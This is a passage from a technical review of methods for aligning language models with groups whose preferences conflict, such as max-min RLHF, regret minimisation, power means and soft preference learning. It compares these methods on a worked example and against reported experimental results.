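The other experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators with conflicting tastes. A single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70 per cent when the groups were equal in size to 42 per cent when the majority was ten times larger. By the minority's standards, the policy trained on such unbalanced data beat the original model about 45 per cent of the time across three datasets, while the max-min policy beat it 56 to 60 per cent of the time.

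But the simulated users were evenly divided by default, so a single reward trained on balanced data is the fairer baseline. Max-min beat that baseline in all six comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence, because each win rate is based on only 50 test prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues measure each group's loss relative to what it could have had. Their method first infers the groups, starting with k copies of the model, one for each group. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, based on all their choices. It then retrains each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by the probability that they belong to that copy's group, and repeats both steps. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it can assign someone 70 per cent to one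 group and 30 per cent to another.

The *regret* of type j under a policy π is

Rⱼ(π) = (average of rⱼ under πⱼ) − (average of rⱼ under π).

Calculating the regret doesn't require a reward model, because a policy trained with DPO determines its reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. The method minimises the largest regret plus the usual KL penalty, counting negative regrets as zero.

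Because constants cancel, a group can't change the outcome by adding 1 to all its scores, as it can under max-min. It can still gain by exaggerating its scores, whereas max-min gives groups a reason to understate them. In the example, if β is very small and the minority doubles its scores, the policy moves from always producing B to producing C 23 per cent of the time.

The paper offers three ways to find the policy:

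- The full algorithm trains a new policy while increasing the weight of types with high regret. It has to generate fresh text and score it with every trained policy at each step.
- A lightweight version, used in the experiments, reweights the original votes and continues DPO training on them.
- The "affine ensemble" version only chooses weights for a mixture of the existing policies. This is a small zero-sum game, and the error after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

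The affine version can't find the compromise. In the example, it selects equal weights, which leave each group with a regret of 0.48, whereas always producing B would leave 0.29. A guarantee of approaching the best mixture helps little here, because every mixture is poor.

The lightweight version can find B, but because it learns from votes, it has the problems of pooled comparisons. Suppose the reweighting gives the two groups equal influence. If people choose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes, the resulting policy produces B 77 per cent of the time, close to the exact answer. If they always vote for the response they prefer, every comparison is tied and the policy stays at the reference.

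The team tested the lightweight version with Mistral 7B on the simulated personalities described earlier and on 1,500 simulated users whose answers followed survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The table gives the largest regret among the four inferred types.

| Method | Country surveys | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO policy trained on all votes | 3.18 | 4.14 |
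| Equal mixture of the trained policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

In both cases the mixture did worse than a single policy trained on pooled votes, possibly because the policies it combines missed compromises. But the type-specific policies also define the rewards used to measure regret, so errors in inferring types affect both the mixture and its score. The survey data may not be a demanding test either, since the best inferred policy for each country predicted its choices with 73.5 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 73.0 for the single DPO policy and 74.0 for policies trained with the true countries known.

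The reweighting was also mild. With the reported 20 rounds and learning rate of 0.01, a type whose regret stayed at 3 would end up with only about 1.8 times the weight of a type with no regret, even if the increases accumulated across rounds. More rounds might reduce the largest regret further.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid comparing rewards between people by measuring what fraction of all possible policies a person likes less than a given policy. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves this fraction unchanged, because neither changes how that person ranks the policies.

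For one prompt with three responses, the possible policies form a triangle, with a corner for each response that a policy could always give. A group's *rank* for a policy is the fraction of the triangle's area that it likes less. If the group scores the responses 1, b and 0, a policy that gives it an average reward of v has rank

v²/b if v ≤ b, and 1 − (1 − v)²/(1 − b) if v ≥ b.

With b = 0.7, always producing B has a rank of 0.70 for both groups. The reference policy has a rank of 0.46 and the equal mixture 0.37.

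*Quantile fairness* selects the policy whose lowest rank across people is as high as possible. The algorithm tries a rank q, computes the reward each person needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone that much. It raises q if one does and lowers q if none does. In the example, quantile fairness selects B every time.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 0.37, for everyone, however many people there are. The proof uses the centre of mass of the set of policies. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any straight cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For three responses, the minimum is 4/9. In the example, the centre is the policy that picks a response at random. That policy ignores everyone's preferences, so the guarantee is weak, though the algorithm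 often does much better.

The *proportional veto core*, which comes from Hervé Moulin's 1981 work, also accounts for group size. Roughly, x per cent of people can veto x per cent of the policies. To find a policy that survives the vetoes, the algorithm lets each of n people in turn remove about 1/n of the total volume, starting with what they like least. In the example, a group can block any policy whose rank for that group is below its population share. The policy of always producing B passes easily. A 60:40 mixture of π₁ and π₂ has a rank of 0.52 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority, so both groups would block it.

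Ranking policies uses more information than ranking responses. In this example, the ordinary Borda count chooses A whatever b is. A version that adds up the groups' ranks for whole policies, weighted by group size, chooses B when b = 0.7. The results differ because a group prefers getting B for certain to a coin toss between A and C only if b is above 0.5. Ranking policies therefore requires each group's value of b, which pairwise votes don't reveal, but it doesn't require a common scale between groups.

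In the paper's experiments, a simulated inspector divides its time between five warehouses, and different people care about different ones. The table shows results for two rules that use raw rewards and two that use ranks. The Gini index is zero when everyone gets the same share of their possible reward. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of those shares, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
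|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda on ranks | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The comparison is biased towards the rank-based rules. The team gave people rewards on randomly different scales, ran the first two rules on those raw rewards, and judged every rule on normalised ones. A developer could instead rescale each person's reward to run from 0 to 1 before applying max-min. The experiment didn't test that baseline, so it shows that mismatched scales cause harm, but not that volumes are the best remedy.

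The rule is also hard to apply to language models. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most random policies then have an average score close to 0.5, and a policy that averages 0.6 outranks more than 99.9 per cent of them. A language model can produce vastly more texts than this, so any sensible policy would have a rank near 1 for every group, and the ranks would barely distinguish between such policies. A developer would therefore have to apply the rule to a short list of distinct candidate responses. Paraphrases on that list would change the volumes, so this rule shares the proportional rule's problem with near-duplicates.

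### Between the average and the minimum

Averaging and max-min are the two ends of a family called *power means*. For positive rewards z₁, …, zₖ with weights αⱼ, the power mean is

M_p = ( Σⱼ αⱼ zⱼ^p )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low rewards count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity only the lowest reward matters. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the weighted geometric mean, or Nash welfare. The table gives the best policy for the example when β is very small and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

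| p | Best policy, b = 0.7 | Best policy, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | B always | A always |
| 0.5 | B always | A 69%, C 31% |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | B always | A 60%, C 40% |
| −1 | B always | A 55%, C 45% |
| −∞ (minimum) | B always | A 50%, C 50% |

With b = 0.7, always producing B is the best policy for every p ≤ 1. It gives both groups 0.7, so its power mean is 0.7. No policy can do better, because the weighted average is at most 0.7 and the power mean is never higher than the weighted average when p ≤ 1. With b = 0.3, the best policy produces the majority's favourite anywhere from half the time to always, depending on p.

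Nash welfare reproduces the proportions of the policy mixture when the compromise is poor and switches to the compromise when it is a good one, which answers the main objection to mixing. If one group doubles its scores, the best policy stays the same, because the measure is multiplied by the same factor for every policy. The best policy does depend on what counts as a reward of zero. With b = 0.7, if the minority adds 1 to all its scores, the best policy produces A 52 per cent of the time and B 48 per cent.

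The next table shows how each rule's result shifts when the minority changes its scores but not its preferences, again with b = 0.7 and a very small β.

| Rule | Original scores | Minority's scores doubled | 1 added to minority's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | B | A 41%, B 59% | A |
| Min-max regret | B | B 77%, C 23% | B |
| Nash welfare | B | B | A 52%, B 48% |
| Quantile fairness | B | B | B |

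It also matters whether the power mean applies to each response's scores or to the groups' average rewards. With b = 0.3, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 0, 0.3 and 0, so a policy that picks the response with the highest minimum score always produces B, and each group gets 0.3. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each group an average of 0.5. Scoring responses one at a time misses this because the coin toss is fair to both groups on average, although neither A nor C is fair on its own.

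### Reusing the trained policies

For p below 1, no simple formula gives the best policy in terms of the per-reward policies. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, get round this by solving a series of ordinary averaging problems. They choose a target c and define the set of reward combinations whose power mean is at least c. The practical version of their method then works as follows:

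1. Combine the trained policies by a weighted product of their token probabilities, starting with equal weights.
2. Estimate the average reward the combined policy earns on each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set. The direction from the current rewards to that point shows which objectives need more weight.
4. Average this direction with those from earlier rounds, use the result as the new weights, and repeat.

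Xiong and Singh prove that a version of the method that trains on preference data approaches the smallest possible distance from the target set. The error from stopping after T rounds shrinks as 1/√T, and the error from limited data shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. The proof assumes linear rewards and data that cover every objective well. In the max-min case, the result also depends on c. With two objectives, a target that misses the best attainable minimum by 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 0.24.

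In the experiments, the team combined versions of Llama 2 7B trained separately for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using p = 0.5 and seven rounds. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, the method ended at a distance of 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for a fixed-weight product of the policies and 0.078 for averaging their parameters. It also came closest at the other four weightings. For harmlessness and humour, it barely improved on the fixed-weight product, with distances of 0.720 and 0.723 respectively at equal weights. The method is designed to minimise this distance, so these results don't show that people would find the answers fairer.

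This method can recover a compromise that mixing misses because it multiplies the policies' probabilities, but the result depends on very small probabilities. Suppose imperfect training left each policy producing B 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 4.7 per cent, with the probability of its least favoured response unchanged. An equally weighted product would then produce B 28 per cent of the time instead of 79 per cent, even though each policy's score on its own objective would fall by only about 0.003. Decoding token by token adds the errors described earlier.

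The table shows which methods can reach a compromise that the trained policies rarely produce.

| Method | Where it searches | Can it reach B? |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | New policies | Yes |
| Min-max regret, full and lightweight | New policies | Yes, though the lightweight version depends on how people vote |
| Min-max regret, affine ensemble | Mixtures of trained policies | No |
| Policy aggregation | All possible policies | Yes |
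| Projection, practical version | Products of trained policies | Yes, if their small probabilities are accurate |

### Lotteries based on majority votes

*Maximal lotteries*, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, use only majority comparisons. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the closely related von Neumann winner, a policy with at least a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to any other. Maximal lotteries randomise when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of people rank three responses A B C, a third B C A and a third C A B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the maximal lottery chooses each response with probability one third.

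If one response beats all the others, the rule always selects it. In the car-free streets example that response is A, so the minority gets nothing even when b = 0.7. The rule works directly with the vote shares that a calibrated ensemble reproduces, and rescaling the rewards does not affect it. But it only follows majorities consistently and does not protect minorities.

### Who chooses the rule

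A critic can object that a fairness rule only moves the disagreement to the choice of rule. People who disagree about car-free streets may also disagree about whether a minority of 40 per cent should get its way half the time, 40 per cent of the time or never. A developer who picks p, a parameter that few users will see, answers that question for them.

One reply is that developers can't avoid choosing a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that training losses already act as rules for combining preferences, though often nobody examines them that way. Ordinary reward training, for instance, follows the Borda count. This is a good reason to choose a rule openly, but it doesn't favour any particular one.

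Another reply starts from axioms, such as the requirement that a policy shouldn't score lower when one group gains and nobody loses. Xiong and Singh use axioms of this kind to motivate power means, and Park and colleagues use a family of rules that satisfies six of them. The axioms narrow the options and give critics something specific to dispute, but they don't determine p, and they are value judgements too. For example, treating all groups symmetrically is less appealing if one of them wants dangerous advice.

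Xiong and Singh let each group choose its own p, weights and target. The system then looks for a policy close to the region where all the groups' target sets overlap, or minimises a combined measure of each group's distance from its own set. The combined measure needs an exponent and a weight for each group, so someone must still choose those values. Someone must also decide who counts as a group. Under max-min, recognising a faction of 1 per cent as a separate group can change the policy for everyone.

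Annotators who know the rule may also misreport their opinions to influence the result. Park and colleagues propose charging people an amount that depends on what they report, set so that honesty is always their best strategy. The proof assumes that people care only about the charge and how far the combined opinion is from their own. Charging annotators for their opinions would also be awkward in practice.

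The most useful reply may be to make less depend on the choice of p. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for building a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. People can then compare how a few policies behave instead of arguing about an exponent. With b = 0.3, a single policy that produces A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible power mean for every p. A portfolio built only from mixtures of existing policies would still miss any compromise that none of those policies produces.

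A developer can also run several rules on the same prompt and see whether they agree. With b = 0.7, every rule in the two tables on power means and rescaled scores picks exemptions when it uses the original scores, but with b = 0.3 they give the majority's favourite anything from half the probability to all of it. People outside the development team should have a say on prompts where the rules disagree.

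## Whether one model can do the work of an ensemble

An ensemble costs more to train and run than a single model, so a developer should check whether one model could produce the same spread of answers. One reward function can sometimes match people's votes on pairs of responses almost as well as an ensemble, if the developer reads its scores as probabilities, but it can't reproduce a polarised population's first choices as well as an ensemble can. A single model trained on people's own answers can reproduce those first choices, at least for multiple-choice questions. The limitation therefore comes from the reward function and the data behind it rather than from using one model.

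### Two causes of preference collapse

If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, preference collapse turns a 60 to 40 split in favour of A into about 98 to 2 at β = 0.1. The policy reproduces the original split at β = 1.

Setting β to 1 does not always solve the problem, because β also controls how closely the policy resembles the reference policy. If the reference policy produces B nine times as often as A, the policy at β = 1 has odds of 1.5/9 for A, so it produces A, the majority's choice, only 14 per cent of the time.

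Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to small values of β. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead attribute it to the reference policy, and prove that replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance doesn't remove the bias. They had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of responses to the same prompts. The reference policy usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the two were much more even.

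Length may explain this. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. But a position that takes longer to argue can also be worded in many more ways, so comparing the probabilities of two texts can exaggerate the bias between the two positions.

### Matching the reward's probabilities

Xiao and colleagues call a policy *preference matching* if π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), where the sum runs over all responses. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry probability. They ask which term R(π(y)) must be added to the reward to make this policy optimal.

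At the optimum, r(y) plus the derivative of π · R(π) must be the same for every response. A preference-matching policy has r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of π · R(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The average of −log π is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Preference matching therefore maximises average reward plus entropy, which is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes every possible text equally likely.

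Such a reference policy is useless for language. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. (Perplexity is low when a model predicts each successive token well.) The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48. The likely cause is that nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ or so possible texts of 100 tokens are meaningless. Even if the reward model scored each of them 100 points below a sensible response, which divides its weight by about 10⁴³, together they could still receive almost all the probability.

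The team's remedy drops the reference policy only for responses whose probability under that policy is at least τ. Other responses keep the usual penalty. This restores fluent text and preserves exact matching among the responses above the threshold, but it can reduce variety. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each, and people like all four equally. Matching would give each a probability of 0.25. Standard training at β = 1 leaves the first at 0.4, and the remedy with τ = 0.3 raises it to 0.625.

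The experiments used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. A 200-token response almost never has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the threshold to single tokens, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference within a pair of responses and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57, an improvement of 29 per cent. That is still a poor match, because a policy would also score 1.57 if it always gave a response that only 21 per cent of people prefer. For OPT-1.3B the paper reports an improvement of 41 per cent, from 1.16 to 0.68, but that run used β = 0.1. In this set-up β divides the reward before the matching starts, so a 60 to 40 split becomes a target of 98 to 2. At β = 1, which the theory requires, the best improvement was 24 per cent.

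The better match didn't increase variety. At β = 1 and τ = 0.3, Llama-2-7B's entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard training, and its responses were more than twice as long.

Exact matching would have drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues want to use it only where no single answer is correct, because elsewhere the policy would repeat annotators' mistakes as often as annotators make them. Exact matching also spreads probability over individual texts, so a position that can be worded well in more ways gets more of it. If position A has four times as many good wordings as position B, and 60 per cent of people prefer any version of A to any version of B, the matched policy produces a version of A 86 per cent of the time.

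### Separating variety from the reference

*Soft preference learning*, the method of Slocum and colleagues, starts from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π₀(y) over the policy's responses, and it is large when the policy writes things that the reference policy rarely would. Standard training gives both terms the weight β. Soft preference learning gives the entropy a weight γ and the cross-entropy a weight ρ, and its optimal policy is proportional to

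π₀(y)^(ρ/γ) · exp( r(y)/γ ).

The table shows how often this policy gives the choice of a 60 per cent majority.

| γ (entropy) | ρ (pull towards the reference) | Reference even | Reference 9 to 1 against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

The first and third rows show standard training, and the last shows preference matching. The fourth row comes close to the population's split under both reference policies and keeps some pressure towards natural text.

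The ratio γ/ρ acts as a temperature on whole responses. Developers usually add variety with a token-level temperature, which flattens the distribution over the next token at every step and so lets small errors accumulate. A temperature on whole responses makes the less likely responses more common but keeps their order of probability the same.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on conversations and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of variety. In all nine combinations, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a token-level temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO with more refined sampling rules.

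A second experiment gave a related model many attempts at mathematics problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, soft preference learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where variety mostly wastes attempts. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Higher whole-response temperatures made it a better guide than it had been before DPO.

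These results support using the method to produce variety, but not yet to represent a population. Proportional answers require γ = 1, which means a temperature of 10 when ρ = 0.1. The team found that quality suffered at high temperatures and that intermediate settings worked best. At a temperature of 2, which the paper uses to illustrate more varied stories, a 60 to 40 split still becomes 88 to 12. Some sharpening may even be desirable, because annotators of the conversation data disagreed 37 per cent of the time and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

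### Where a single reward fails

With three or more responses, neither method guarantees proportional answers. Slocum and colleagues prove proportionality only for populations that follow the Plackett–Luce model. This model assumes that one set of scores explains everybody's choices, which isn't true of a polarised population.

In the earlier case, 60 per cent of residents rank the positions on car-free streets A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them C, B, A, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27 predict that 57 per cent prefer A to B, 57 per cent prefer B to C and 63 per cent prefer A to C. The mean squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.16 for the best reward function when it is used to predict that everyone prefers the higher-scoring position.

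The behaviour is much further off than the predictions. The next table assumes an even reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, standard training, β = 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 0% |
| Single reward, soft preference learning, γ = 0.2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Single reward, preference matching | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| Mixture of two policies, one per group | 60% | 0% | 40% |

No value of β or γ solves this. B scores above C, so every policy trained on these scores produces B more often than C, although 40 per cent of residents rank C first and nobody ranks B first.

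A single reward function can produce the mixture's behaviour at β = 1 by scoring A at log 0.6, C at log 0.4 and B very low. But it would then predict that almost nobody prefers B to C, when 60 per cent do. Its mean squared error of 0.17 would be slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward's. For this population, one Bradley–Terry reward can fit the comparisons or the first choices, but not both.

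The single reward could be closer to the truth in another city. If a third of residents there ranked the positions A, B, C, and the rest divided equally among the other five orders, every comparison would again split 60 to 40. But first choices would be about 47, 27 and 27 per cent for A, B and C, which the preference-matching policy fits far better than the 60–0–40 mixture does. An ensemble can represent either city, whereas a single Bradley–Terry reward can represent only something like the second. A developer can't tell from pairwise votes which city the data came from.

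### A fairer baseline for ensembles

Halpern and colleagues compared their ensembles only with the all-or-nothing reward, so an ensemble could easily beat that baseline and still be less accurate than a single ordinary reward model.

How much an ensemble can improve on the fairer baseline depends on how people's rankings combine. The table gives the lowest mean squared error for three populations.

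| Population | All-or-nothing reward | Single graded reward | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A B C, 40% C B A | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 60% A B C, 40% B C A | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A third each A B C, B C A, C A B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |

In the second population everyone prefers B to C, which requires a large gap between their scores, but only 60 per cent prefer A to B and only 60 per cent prefer A to C. No three scores can fit all of these preferences, and the best-fitting scores are off by about 17 percentage points on a typical pair. An ensemble has an advantage in this case, but nobody has yet measured how often real preferences look like this.

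The comparison would take almost no extra work. The first member of each ensemble already fits the vote shares with graded predictions, so Halpern and colleagues would only need to evaluate those predictions. Detecting a difference as small as 0.001 would take about 900 independent test comparisons with four votes each. It would be more informative to ask new annotators to choose among three or more responses, because a graded reward and a mixture make very different predictions about such choices.

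### One model conditioned on a user

A model can also take an extra input that indicates whose preferences to follow. Poddar and colleagues proposed *variational preference learning* in 2024. In this method, a network takes a few of a user's past comparisons and infers a short list of numbers, z, that describes the user. The reward model then uses z to score responses. PAL, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, describes each user as a blend of a few shared prototypes.

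If the policy takes z as an input too, and the developer draws z at random from the population, the result is

∫ π(y | x, z) p(z) dz,

which is a policy mixture whose members share one network. It can produce 60–0–40, so in this sense one model can do everything an ensemble does, with less storage.

The extra requirement is data that link each person's votes, which would distinguish the two cities above. In the polarised city, everyone who prefers A to C also prefers B to C, but in the other city only 78 per cent do. A dataset of anonymous vote shares lacks this information, and a calibrated ensemble is designed for such datasets. Halpern and colleagues also object that personalised models sometimes need strong assumptions about the hidden description z.

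Users can also describe themselves directly. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) represents a user as a target profile, such as a high value for care and a moderate one for authority. A prompted language model scores each candidate response on every attribute, guided by a few scored examples, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the target. This requires no new training, and the scores show why the system chose that response. But the method can only select among existing responses, and a profile doesn't indicate how common such users are.

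### Prompts that assign a viewpoint

The simplest option is to skip reward training and tell an ordinary model to answer as different personas, drawn in proportion to the population. Halpern and colleagues reject this because models playing a role often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers and miss finer differences between groups. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and differed markedly from survey results. Personas that answer alike would produce little spread, however well the developer weighted them.

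*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers were erratic and didn't match the cultures they were supposed to represent.

The same experiments cast doubt on the surveys that researchers use to measure such a match. Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every question had four options, a shift of that size would be about the same as moving one step on a third of them. They also found that how well a model matched a culture on a few value dimensions barely predicted how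 well it matched on others.

The design may overstate the instability because the models ran at a temperature of zero and so always gave their most likely answer. A model whose probability for an option falls from 51 to 49 per cent then appears to change its answer completely, although its distribution of answers has hardly moved. Researchers who want to know whether a model matches a population should record the probabilities and average them over several formats, for ensembles as well as personas.

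### Training on people's own answers

A developer can avoid comparisons by training one model to predict what people said. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, individual ratings, poems and random draws. Each training example is a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

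The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so that output teaches it about the whole population. Later outputs teach it to adjust to the individual. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so if 60 per cent of people answer A and 40 per cent answer C, the best prediction is 60 per cent for A, 0 for B and 40 for C. This avoids both preference collapse and the ambiguity of pairwise votes.

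The team started with pretrained Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained them further, and compared their answers with known distributions on seven unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) between the models' answers and people's answers on one of these datasets, a set of international opinion surveys.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
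|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning improved on the pretrained model in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. So most of its advantage over instruction-tuned models comes from avoiding the damage that instruction tuning does. But the pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers, and the divergence covers only those answers. Spectrum Tuning raised the valid share above 90 per cent, which makes the model usable without examples in the prompt.

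It also produced more variety. On 22 tasks with many correct outputs, 100 attempts from a description alone gave an average of 37 different valid outputs, compared with 12 for instruction-tuned models and 6 for pretrained ones. The choice of training data mattered too. With the same number of examples, average divergence was 0.111 after training on tasks with a single correct answer and 0.086 after training on varied tasks.

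Other methods from 2025 add a diversity bonus to preference training or prompt a model for several answers at once. Unlike Spectrum Tuning, neither approach is designed to match a particular population's proportions.

The evidence doesn't yet extend to the long, argued responses that an ensemble's policies are meant to write. The tests of proportion used questions with at most seven options. On open-ended prompts, people judged only the Gemma version of Spectrum Tuning. It produced more distinct valid responses than the pretrained and instruction-tuned models on one set of prompts, but did no better than the pretrained model on another. It also often ignored instructions such as a limit of five words. Spectrum Tuning has no step that favours good answers over common ones.

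The choice therefore depends largely on what data the developer has collected. If the data are people's own answers to short questions, Spectrum Tuning is the better starting point. If they are linked comparisons, a conditioned model can represent many viewpoints with one network. An ensemble makes most sense when the only data are anonymous votes on finished responses, though such votes don't determine its members' first choices.

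Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that one model can't both give the best single reply and cover a range of replies, because the two goals conflict too much. A developer might then keep a separate model for each goal and choose between them for each request.
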